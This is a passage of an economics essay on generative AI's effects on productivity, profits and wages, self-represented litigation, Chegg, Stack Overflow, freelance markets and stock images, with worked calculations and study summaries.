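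Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it doesn't rule out gains that matter. An improvement of half a percent in a $30 trillion economy would be worth $150 billion a year, and it could easily be missed in productivity figures that swing between 1.6% and 3.6% within a year.

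### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025) tries to estimate the eventual gain without waiting for national data. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on individual activities to the productivity of a whole economy.

The reasoning starts from the fact that a country's GDP, Y, equals the total cost of the tasks that produce it, if markets are competitive and costs include a normal return on capital. Suppose AI cuts the cost of task i, which was Cᵢ, by a fraction sᵢ. The country can now produce what it did before and have resources worth C₁s₁ + C₂s₂ + … left over. If those resources are as useful elsewhere, output can rise by that amount. Dividing by Y gives

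productivity gain ≈ (C₁/Y)s₁ + (C₂/Y)s₂ + … = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving.

If AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 10% of GDP by 20%, productivity rises by 2%. Multiplying the two percentages is an approximation for small changes, because large savings alter the tasks' shares of GDP.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP and that automating 23% of those would pay within ten years. The affected share is therefore 4.6% of GDP. He put the saving on labour costs at 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives

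4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these inputs with those of two other teams. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and found a gain ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, considers three scenarios for 2030 and does not say which is most likely.

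| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

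Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the logarithm of cost, so 0.80 means that the cost falls by about 55%. Multiplying their extreme inputs gives 14.4%, close to the 13.4% from their full model, so the disagreement comes mainly from the inputs rather than the approximation. Doubling each of Acemoglu's first three inputs would multiply his result by eight, to 5.3%.

Even his estimate of a 0.66% gain would be worth about $200 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, slightly more than the survey's estimate of consumer surplus. Adding the two figures would double-count some gains, because users included some of their gains at work when they answered the survey.

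At least two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date because models have become more capable. He obtained the 27% by averaging results from an early experiment on writing with ChatGPT and the study of customer-support agents, who used an even older assistant. The 23% came from research on computer vision, not language models. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year, and evidence that new models complete increasingly long software tasks. Cheaper and more capable models raise the share of tasks worth automating and the saving on each one, and they probably widen the range of exposed tasks.

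However, cost savings rise more slowly than AI capability because people have to find and fix the AI's mistakes. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, note that in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of complex legal work. Acemoglu argued that his own result might be too high because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check.

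Even with better inputs, the formula would give no weight to anything new that AI makes possible, because a task that nobody performs today has a share of zero in GDP. The formula also leaves out faster research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers its most serious omission. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, see signs that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", meaning one that makes research itself cheaper and so raises growth for a long time. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical work such as laboratory experiments slows it down. They call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some ways AI and research could speed each other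 up.

Other omissions make the result too high. The formula values freed labour at its old wage, so when Lena's employer cuts her hours, her eight hours still count as $320, even though her next job pays $240 for them. Acemoglu adds that some new AI tasks, such as designing manipulative content, may raise GDP while making people worse off.

Better forecasts of AI's abilities may not settle whether time saved at work becomes extra output. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

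### Profits, wages and what investors expected

Share prices offer an early estimate of who would gain, since they reflect the profits investors expect. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) had an OpenAI model estimate whether a tool like ChatGPT, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 work tasks without loss of quality. They then used millions of online employee profiles to work out how exposed each listed American company's workforce was to these tools.

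The "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio buys shares in the fifth of companies most exposed to generative AI and bets against the least exposed fifth. It earned more than 0.4% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its total return was over 9% by the end of March 2023. The daily gap was about as large between companies in the same industry, which suggests that it did not simply reflect a rise in technology shares for other reasons. Results varied by industry. Financial companies lost value overall, although the more exposed ones did better than the rest, and in real estate and leasing the more exposed companies did worse.

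Eisfeldt and colleagues name two ways in which exposure could raise profits. A company might replace employees with cheaper software, or its employees might produce more with the software's help. The portfolio's return would look the same in both cases, though replacing employees transfers some income from workers to shareholders, while helping them does not necessarily do so. The portfolio also measures only the gap between two groups of companies, so it could rise even if investors expected no increase in total profits. It does show that investors did not expect competition to force companies to pass all the savings on to customers.

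Evidence that employers are already replacing people is mixed. Using payroll records up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 15–16% relative to less exposed ones. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations had begun to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Imas thinks both findings may be right, with AI's own effect starting around 2024. Freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, were affected sooner.

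In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers as a group receive none of the gain because labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If output without AI would be 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, then output with AI is 132, with about 59 going to workers and 73 to owners. The owners' net gain is smaller than 33 because some of their extra income only repays the cost of building more computers. The effect also varies among workers, with wages 11.5% lower than without AI in office and professional jobs and 34% higher in other jobs.

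### Work that nobody did before

Hulten's formula gives no weight to new activities, so evidence of them has to come from particular markets, and American courts provide some. In federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. Zhang, Esposito and Yang report that it had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year.

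Their model explains how AI could cause this. A person with a claim worth v can hire a lawyer for a fee p and win with probability π_L. The person can also draft the documents alone, at a cost d in time and effort, and win with a lower probability π_S. A third choice is to drop the claim. AI reduces the cost of drafting by a fraction a. People represent themselves when

(1 − a)d / π_S ≤ v ≤ [p − (1 − a)d] / (π_L − π_S).

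People represent themselves when a claim is large enough to be worth taking to court but too small for a lawyer's better odds to justify the fee. Suppose a lawyer costs $9,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone spends $3,000 worth of effort and wins 30% of the time. Without AI, people represent themselves if their claims are worth between $10,000 and $20,000. If AI halves the effort, the range widens to $5,000 to $25,000. The added claims below $10,000 are market expansion, because people would otherwise have dropped them, while those above $20,000 are substitution, because lawyers would otherwise have handled them.

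To test whether AI was responsible, the researchers compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, reasoning that new court rules or backlogs would affect both. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison, since around 90% of them already had no lawyer and that share could hardly rise. Another piece of evidence is that self-representation rose most where people must write a long complaint, for example from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits, while California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form, saw no rise. None of this shows directly that the people filing used AI, and all three authors work for an AI company.

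Whether lawyers lost business depends on the starting year. Between 2022 and 2025, cases in which one side had no lawyer rose by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, and cases with lawyers on both sides rose by 21%. But there were 3% fewer cases with lawyers on both sides in 2025 than in 2019. Household spending on legal services stayed above its earlier trend, so market expansion probably accounts for much of the increase.

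However, the new lawsuits create value only to the extent that they correct real wrongs or deter future ones, and a weak claim that AI has made cheap to file does neither. When a plaintiff wins $8,000, the defendant loses the same amount, and both the defendant and the court bear costs that the model does not include.

AI has not lowered prices at the largest American law firms, which reported 13% more revenue in 2025 on almost the same number of billable hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that price-sensitive clients may be moving to cheaper firms that use AI, leaving the leading firms with clients who will pay more. Much of this shift began before generative AI, so AI can explain only part of it. If the quality of the work hasn't changed, higher fees transfer money from clients to lawyers.

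Mathematics offers a clearer case of AI producing something new. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Carollo and colleagues cite it, along with the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. The proof did not take sales from an existing product. Mathematicians who had worked on the problem lost the chance to solve it first, but everyone in the field can use the result.

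Putting a price on the proof is much harder. Anyone can use a published theorem for free, so there are no sales to show its value. The $1 million prize for solving the problem would only move money from a foundation to the winner. Mathematicians might have found a proof by themselves in ten or fifty years, in which case AI's contribution is the benefit of having it earlier. That benefit could be large if the methods help engineers or other researchers in the meantime. If they do not, the benefit is mostly satisfied curiosity, minus the cost of the computing.

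## Homework help and question-and-answer sites

AI has mostly replaced existing services for homework help and programming questions, whereas new lawsuits and new theorems add to what people did before. The two clearest cases are the homework service Chegg and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The Economist suggests that AI hit them early because chatbots could do much of what they did without any adaptation, and because mistakes did little harm, since a programmer can usually spot faulty code before using it.

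### Chegg's decline

Chegg's main product, Chegg Study, offered a database of 46 million textbook and exam answers, plus experts who answered new questions, for up to $19.95 a month. Most of the answers came from freelancers in India. Chegg used more than 70,000 of these freelancers in early 2021, according to a Forbes investigation quoted in Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg*.

| Year | Revenue | Market value at year end |
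|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $776 million | $4.45 billion |
| 2022 | $767 million | $3.17 billion |
| 2024 | $618 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $377 million | $102 million |
| 2026 | about $200 million (forecast) | $74 million (3 November) |

The revenue figures come from Chegg's reports, the year-end values from Stock Analysis' *Chegg, Inc. (CHGG)* (2026), and the November value from StockStory's *Chegg's (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026). The forecast for 2026 combines Chegg's results for the second and third quarters with its guidance for the other two.

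Chegg had 5.0 million subscribers at the end of 2022. In its February 2026 earnings release, it mentioned only "more than a million students" on Chegg Study. The earlier count includes other subscriptions, so the two figures don't show exactly how many people left. The company laid off a fifth of its workforce in late 2024 and about 640 more people, or 56% of those remaining, in two rounds in 2025. Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American securities regulator, lists 595 employees at the end of 2025. These staff figures exclude the freelancers.

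### How much of the fall was due to AI

Chegg's shares reached their highest closing price, $113.51, on 12 February 2021, according to Macrotrends' *Chegg*. That was 21 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They closed 2022 at $25.27, a month after the release, and stood at $0.68 in early November 2026. The share of the total fall that had happened by the end of 2022 is therefore

(113.51 − 25.27) / (113.51 − 0.68) = 78%.

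Most of the dollar loss came before ChatGPT could have done much harm, but the later fall was larger in percentage terms. The shares fell 78% from their peak to the end of 2022, and 97% from then to November 2026.

Chegg's share price first fell mainly because investors had expected too much. The company had grown fast while universities taught remotely. In November 2021 it cut its revenue forecast and reported "significantly" fewer enrolments, which it blamed on new Covid variants, a strong job market and fatigue (Ebrahim, *Chegg Cuts Revenue Guidance as Enrollments Fall; Shares Slump*, 2021). The shares lost 48.8% the next day. Shareholders then sued, alleging that Chegg had concealed how temporary its growth was, according to Glancy Law, a firm that represents investors. Yet subscriber numbers rose by 5% in the year to the last quarter of 2021 (Chegg, *Q4 21 Press Release*) and by another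 8% the year after. Chegg's revenue had stopped growing by the time ChatGPT arrived, but its customers had not begun to leave.

Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said in May 2023 that ChatGPT had not noticeably affected new sign-ups until March, when student interest in it jumped. The company's shares fell by almost half (Fortune, *Chegg's shares tumbled nearly 50%*, 2023).

In its annual report, Chegg also blames Google. In August 2024 Google widely introduced AI Overviews, AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Chegg depended on students finding its pages through Google, and many now had no reason to click. Revenue fell by about 19% over the two years to 2024 and by 39% in 2025 alone, which fits Chegg's account. But chatbots, the other generative AI substitute for Chegg, also improved over that period, and Chegg had an interest in blaming Google because it sued the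 company in February 2025. Chegg also describes retention among its remaining subscribers as high, which is better evidence because it suggests that the main problem is a lack of new students arriving at the site.

General mismanagement is unlikely to explain Chegg's decline, because its businesses shrank at very different rates. Revenue from academic services fell by 43% in 2025, while revenue from language lessons and workplace courses fell by only 7%. In the third quarter of 2026, the declines were 50% and 6%, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

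### Test preparation and language learning

Chatbots replace test-preparation firms less directly because students who must sit an exam without help need to know the material, and finished answers are of limited use to them. AI could still take business from these firms by teaching the same material for less. Their record so far differs from Chegg's. China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects severely damaged New Oriental, TAL and Gaotu, but all three were growing quickly again by 2024. They grew from a low base and sell much besides exam courses, so this is weak evidence about test preparation itself. Even a thriving test-preparation firm may add little value to society if its students are competing for a fixed number of places.

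Duolingo, a language-learning app, is still growing, although it looked as exposed as Chegg because a chatbot can hold a conversation in French. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by 13.7% to $309 million and its daily users by 29% to 64.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). One likely reason is that people open Duolingo to practise, which nobody can do for them. The company has also used AI in its product, for example in video calls with an animated character.

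Duolingo's revenue per daily user fell by about 12% over the year (1.137 / 1.29 = 0.88). Management says it is prioritizing teaching quality and user growth. Competition from free chatbots may also discourage the company from charging more, though the figures cannot show that.

### Who gained from Chegg's losses

Chegg's accounts allow a rough version of the calculation for Ruth's homework company. The costs below exclude asset write-downs, which were very large in 2024.

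| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $618 million | $377 million | −$241 million |
| Costs | $677 million | $492 million | −$186 million |
| Operating loss | $60 million | $115 million | +$55 million |

Chegg's revenue fell by $241 million, but its operating loss grew by only $55 million because it spent $186 million less on staff, contractors, advertising and computing. Its owners therefore bore about 23% of the lost revenue that year, compared with 75% in Ruth's case. The lasting effect on them is smaller, because about half of the increase in the operating loss came from the cost of carrying out the layoffs.

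Like the $5 that Ruth's company no longer spent, the $186 million is a saving only to the extent that the people and computers did equally valuable work elsewhere. Finding such work was probably harder for a freelance physics tutor in India, whose other clients were also turning to chatbots, than for a software engineer in California.

Shareholders' losses look larger if we count the profits they no longer expect. From the end of 2022 to November 2026, Chegg's market value fell by about $3.1 billion. At a 10% annual return, that is equivalent to losing $310 million a year. Roughly 550 companies would need losses of that size to offset the $172 billion a year that American users say they gain from AI. This calculation leaves out workers' losses and assumes that AI caused the whole fall in Chegg's value.

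A student who replaces a $19.95 monthly subscription with a free chatbot saves about $239 a year, and gains at least that much if the chatbot is at least as useful to them. As with Ruth, part of that gain is a transfer from the company's owners and part may be new value. Chegg's experts sometimes replied within 15 minutes, but a chatbot replies in seconds. It can also attempt new questions, while Chegg's database held only questions that had already been asked.

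Many students who use chatbots never paid Chegg. The investment bank Needham surveyed college students in 2024, and Sherwood News quotes the results. The share who planned to use ChatGPT rose from 43% in spring to 62% in autumn, while the share who planned to use Chegg fell from 38% to 30%. Even if every student who gave up Chegg switched to ChatGPT, they would account for only 8 points of ChatGPT's 19-point gain. At least 11 points came from other students. Some of them probably gave up another website or a human tutor, and others, like Omar, had used nothing.

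### What students learn

Omar's use of the chatbot could destroy value, even though he is happy with it and no company lost a sale. If he would otherwise have solved the problems himself, the chatbot may have replaced his own practice. If the lost learning is worth more than $10 to him, his use destroys more value than it creates.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in late 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, and published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Teachers first reviewed a mathematics topic, and students then practised in one of three ways, depending on their class. One group had only books and notes. A second could also use a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had the same model with instructions to withhold the answer and give hints written with teachers' help. All the students then took an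 exam without any aids.

| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Students with the plain chatbot often asked for the solution and copied it. The tutoring version's hints prevented most of the harm, but they did not raise exam results, although practice scores improved greatly. The trial covered a few lessons at one school, and the model often got the mathematics wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes, which makes copying more rewarding and could make hints more useful.

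The trial's comparison group worked without AI, so the results show what may happen to users like Omar. Chegg's former customers, however, would otherwise have used Chegg. When Forbes interviewed 52 students who used Chegg, 42 admitted to using it to cheat. A student who once copied answers from Chegg and now copies them from ChatGPT probably learns no less than before. The losses in learning are therefore likely to be concentrated among the new users, whose gains would otherwise count entirely as new value.

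Such a loss in learning would not show up in a company's accounts or in a survey of users. In the trial, students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

### Measuring the decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow lets people ask questions and read answers for free. Volunteers write the answers, other users vote on them, and anyone can find them through a search engine. The number of new questions had been falling slowly for years before 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overestimate AI's effect.

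Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs dealt with this by using comparison groups. They looked for forums that resembled Stack Overflow but that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums, one Chinese and one Russian, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. The other two were mathematics forums, because the ChatGPT of 2022 was bad at mathematics. The method, called difference-in-differences, treats the change on those forums as an estimate of what would have happened to Stack Overflow anyway:

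effect = (Stack Overflow after / before) ÷ (comparison forums after / before) − 1.

*Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024) estimated that posts on Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to comparison forums within six months of ChatGPT's release. As a hypothetical example, if posts fell from 100 to 66 on Stack Overflow and from 100 to 88 on the comparison forums, the relative change would be 0.66 / 0.88 − 1, or a fall of 25%. A 2023 draft of the paper estimated an average fall of 16% and noted that it was getting larger.

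The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound because some Chinese and Russian programmers reached ChatGPT through foreign connections, which would have reduced activity on the comparison forums too. The estimate could also be too high, since China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and that may have changed how Chinese programmers spent their time. Using four forums makes it less likely that one local event explains the result. The mathematics forums would not work as a comparison today because AI now proves major theorems.

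In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found that Stack Overflow lost about 12% of its daily visitors, but they found no decline in developer communities on Reddit. They argue that this is because Reddit's users have social ties to each other, while Stack Overflow discourages small talk and focuses on answering questions. Programmers also go to Reddit for opinions and career advice, which ChatGPT may have replaced less well. Either explanation fits the evidence from Duolingo that people keep using a service when they want more from it than an answer. But the data end in March 2023, so they cover only the first four months after ChatGPT's release.

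The two studies disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found no clear change in how highly other users rated the posts.

Neha Sharma and Simin Li studied about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 in a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton. Users label each question with tags, such as the name of a programming language, and Sharma and Li call a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. After seven months, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

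These figures imply about 80,000 posts a month on existing topics and 43,000 novel ones before ChatGPT. Most of the rise in the novel share therefore came from a fall in routine questions, and only a little from additional novel ones. The definition of novelty is also broad. More than a third of questions met it even before ChatGPT, so many of them must have been ordinary problems with an unusual combination of tags.

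Sharma concludes that humans still handle problems that nobody has solved before. That described 2023 well but no longer holds on Stack Overflow. By December 2025 the site was receiving fewer than 10,000 new questions of any kind a month, less than a quarter of the monthly number of novel questions before ChatGPT. Most novel questions must therefore have moved elsewhere too, either to much-improved AI tools or to places such as project pages and chat groups.

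### From public answers to private chats

Stack Overflow was free to use, so programmers who switched to a chatbot saved no fee, and this case involves much less of a transfer than Chegg's. Stack Overflow lost visitors it could show advertisements to, and it dismissed about a third of its staff in 2023. Programmers gained time because they no longer had to wait for a volunteer or risk having a moderator close their question as a duplicate. Volunteers also got back the hours they had spent answering questions, though many enjoyed the work or used it to build a reputation.

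Later readers are the main people who could lose. Suppose a programmer gains $5 by getting an answer from a chatbot at once instead of waiting a day for a public one. If the public answer would have saved 200 later readers 10 cents' worth of time each, they lose $20. Total surplus falls by $15, even though the programmer made a sensible choice.

That loss occurs only if later readers cannot get an equally good answer themselves. For a routine question, they can ask the same chatbot, so the public answer adds little value. For a problem with new software, the chatbot may fail to find the answer or may need several attempts. Two hundred people may then each repeat work that one of them could have done for all. Better models reduce this waste because they solve more problems at the first attempt.

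On a public forum, other users also point out errors, add warnings and write new answers when the software changes, and readers can see which solution got more votes. In a private chat, only one person sees the mistake. If they correct it, other users benefit only if the provider learns from the conversation, and rival providers don't benefit at all. Fewer public answers also leave less material for training future models.

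Both companies now sell access to their archives. Chegg earned $10.8 million from licensing content in 2025, about 5% of the $224 million in subscription revenue it lost that year. Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Payments for existing answers are mostly transfers from AI companies to the archives' owners. The payments create value if they lead people to write answers they would not otherwise have written. That is doubtful in Stack Overflow's case because the volunteers who write its answers receive none of the money.

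## Freelancers, artists, writers and musicians

Stack Overflow's volunteers lost an audience, but freelance writers, translators, illustrators and musicians can lose their income because they sell the kinds of text, pictures and sound that AI now produces.

AI can create value even when these creators lose, if clients, readers and viewers get more or better works. If AI works only replace similar human ones, most of the change is a transfer, apart from the labour saved in making them. Telling these cases apart requires data on buyers as well as sellers. Research on freelancing mostly covers sellers, while research on stock images and books covers both.

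### How researchers compare freelancers

Online platforms such as Upwork match clients with freelancers for short jobs. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains why economists looked there first for generative AI's effects on work. Employment contracts change slowly and cover many tasks, some of which AI can't do, but a client who needs one product description can just stop hiring.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They used difference-in-differences, as the Stack Overflow researchers did, and estimated

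jobs or earnings = β × (exposed occupation, after release) + freelancer's usual level + month effect + other factors.

The usual level removes lasting differences between freelancers, and the month effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a slow January. β then measures the extra change for exposed freelancers after the AI tool's release. The exposed group was writers, editors and proofreaders for ChatGPT, and designers, image editors and artists for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out several months earlier. The estimates for the two groups were almost identical, so a chance slump in one trade is a less likely explanation.

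*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counted job posts instead of freelancers' jobs, and compared writing and coding posts with posts for work that relies on manual skills. The Decoder breaks these posts down by field. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) compared demand for different skills with its expected trend, and *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst et al., 2025) summarises the results.

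| Type of work | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | Jobs per freelancer | −2.0% | Hui and colleagues |
| Writing and editing | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% | Hui and colleagues |
| Design and image editing | Jobs per freelancer | −2.1% | Hui and colleagues |
| Design and image editing | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% | Hui and colleagues |
| Writing | Job posts | −30% | The Decoder |
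| Software and web development | Job posts | −21% | The Decoder |
| Image creation | Job posts | −17% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Writing and translation | Demand | −20% to −50% | del Rio-Chanona and colleagues |

The gap between 2% and 30% is smaller than it looks. A typical freelancer in the Upwork data started a job only once every two or three months, and the 2% is only a rough percentage because it comes from applying a logarithm-like formula to data with so many months without new jobs. Hui and colleagues also report that a writer's chance of starting a new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth. Their data end five months after ChatGPT's release, and the job-post data end after eight months.

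All of these estimates measure the change in jobs like writing relative to comparison jobs like video editing. If clients use the money they save on writing to hire video editors, posts for video jobs rise, and the measured gap exaggerates the loss to freelancers as a whole. ChatGPT also affects some of the comparison jobs, which causes an error in the other direction.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that AI cut the value of transactions on an online labour market by 31.5%. In the shrinking trades, clients' demand fell immediately, while the supply of freelancers fell later and by less, so more freelancers competed for each remaining job.

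### Writing and translation compared with programming

The early studies found losses in both programming and writing, but the two have since diverged. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between 2023 and 2025. Content writing's share of all posts then fell by nearly a third, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% a year later.

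The trend in programming is more mixed. Over the same year, mobile app development rose from 5.5% to 7.8% of posts, while web development fell by two percentage points. Work on AI itself is another source of jobs, and Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for AI-related tasks rose soon after ChatGPT's release. Clients now also want freelancers to connect AI models to their software or make videos with AI tools. Clients' stated budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts of the same type in the same month. This doesn't show that a freelancer earns 52% more for the same effort, because stated budgets may differ from actual pay and AI projects tend to combine slightly more tasks.

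Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers complement each other. Their comparison is also only descriptive. A simple story in which freelancers lose ground where people use ChatGPT heavily and gain it elsewhere fits 43 of the 63 types of work.

Research by Yilmaz and others, cited by Hui and colleagues, found that Google's machine translation had reduced translators' employment before ChatGPT was released. A fall in translation jobs since 2022 therefore combines the effects of chatbots and machine translation, which was already spreading.

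*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) has the most direct evidence on where the lost writing jobs went. It uses records of what thousands of firms spent on freelance marketplaces and AI providers between 2021 and 2025, and finds that the same firms that cut back on freelancers were buying AI instead. If the AI's work is as good, these firms gain the difference in cost.

Yet most of the writing people do with AI probably doesn't replace a freelancer's work. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, after they excluded schoolwork. Few of the people who use generative AI ever paid someone to write a blog post or a product description. Market expansion therefore likely accounts for many more uses than substitution, though each of those uses may be worth far less than a commissioned article.

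### Who gains when freelance work gets cheaper

Freelancers who keep their clients can still lose income through lower prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelancers, and thirteen reported both. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind" because each freelancer adopts AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls when competitors and clients have the same tools.

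One freelancer described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but said people now charge $1, $2 or $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then design templates and AI. Another said that clients who offered less would explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use this threat to lower the price even if they never use AI.

If the price of a logo falls from $5 to $2, a client who would have bought it anyway gains $3 and the designer loses $3, which is a transfer. New value comes from clients who would buy a logo at $2 but not at $5, and from the designer's saved time. One designer told Hasan that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes 15 minutes at most. The time he saves is worth a lot if he has other work to do, but not much if every other designer is looking for the same work.

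Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly. Most of the 30 were students whom Hasan recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews show how prices can fall, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found a related pattern in a much larger sample of 49,610 Upwork workers with 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang trained a model to predict how many contracts each worker would win, then measured how much the prediction depended on the worker's skills, education and reputation, and how much on the hourly rate. After ChatGPT's release, the weight of skills and reputation fell by 7.8% in the work most exposed to AI relative to work with no exposure, and the weight of price rose by 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper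 workers. The effects were largest at the end of the period, so the market was still changing.

This is probably because AI narrows the gap between good and average work, so clients have less reason to pay more for a freelancer with a strong record. If so, clients get better work from average freelancers, which is new value, and pay the best freelancers a smaller premium, which is a transfer. The change could have other causes, since Siddiq and Zhang had only one snapshot of most profiles and prices, from March 2026.

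Many freelancers believe that skill protects them. Eleven of the sixteen who told Hasan that AI was replacing freelancers said it threatened other people: beginners, those doing basic tasks, or those in other fields. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, likewise argues that complex expertise has held up better than standard services. But Hui and colleagues found that writers and designers with better records on Upwork lost at least as much as the rest. These findings are compatible if AI's effect depends on the kind of work rather than how well someone does it. For example, ChatGPT competes with even an excellent writer of product descriptions, but not with a developer who can finish a half-built AI project.

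### Stock images before and after AI

For creative goods, researchers can also see what happened to buyers. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the platform began accepting AI images as long as sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, it kept them out of some markets, such as pictures with brand names. Goldberg and Lam used those markets to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without AI. In *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, Goldberg (2026) gives newer estimates from the same research.

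| | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | large fall | −28% |
| Predicted quality of new images | +2% | +10% |

The columns differ, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the directions are the same in both. If the platform would have sold 100 images without AI, the newer estimates imply that it sold 182 with AI, of which 72 were human-made and 110 AI-made. Of the 110 AI sales, 28 replaced sales of human-made images and 82 were additional. About three quarters of AI sales on this platform were therefore market expansion, and a quarter were business stealing.

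Because the platform sets one price for all images, buyers gained from finding pictures that suited them rather than from price cuts. Goldberg and Lam measured variety with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to images so that similar images get similar numbers, and found that variety rose by 28–35%. They measured quality by the number of sales a model predicts for an image. Human-made images also improved on this measure, by 2%, which suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones.

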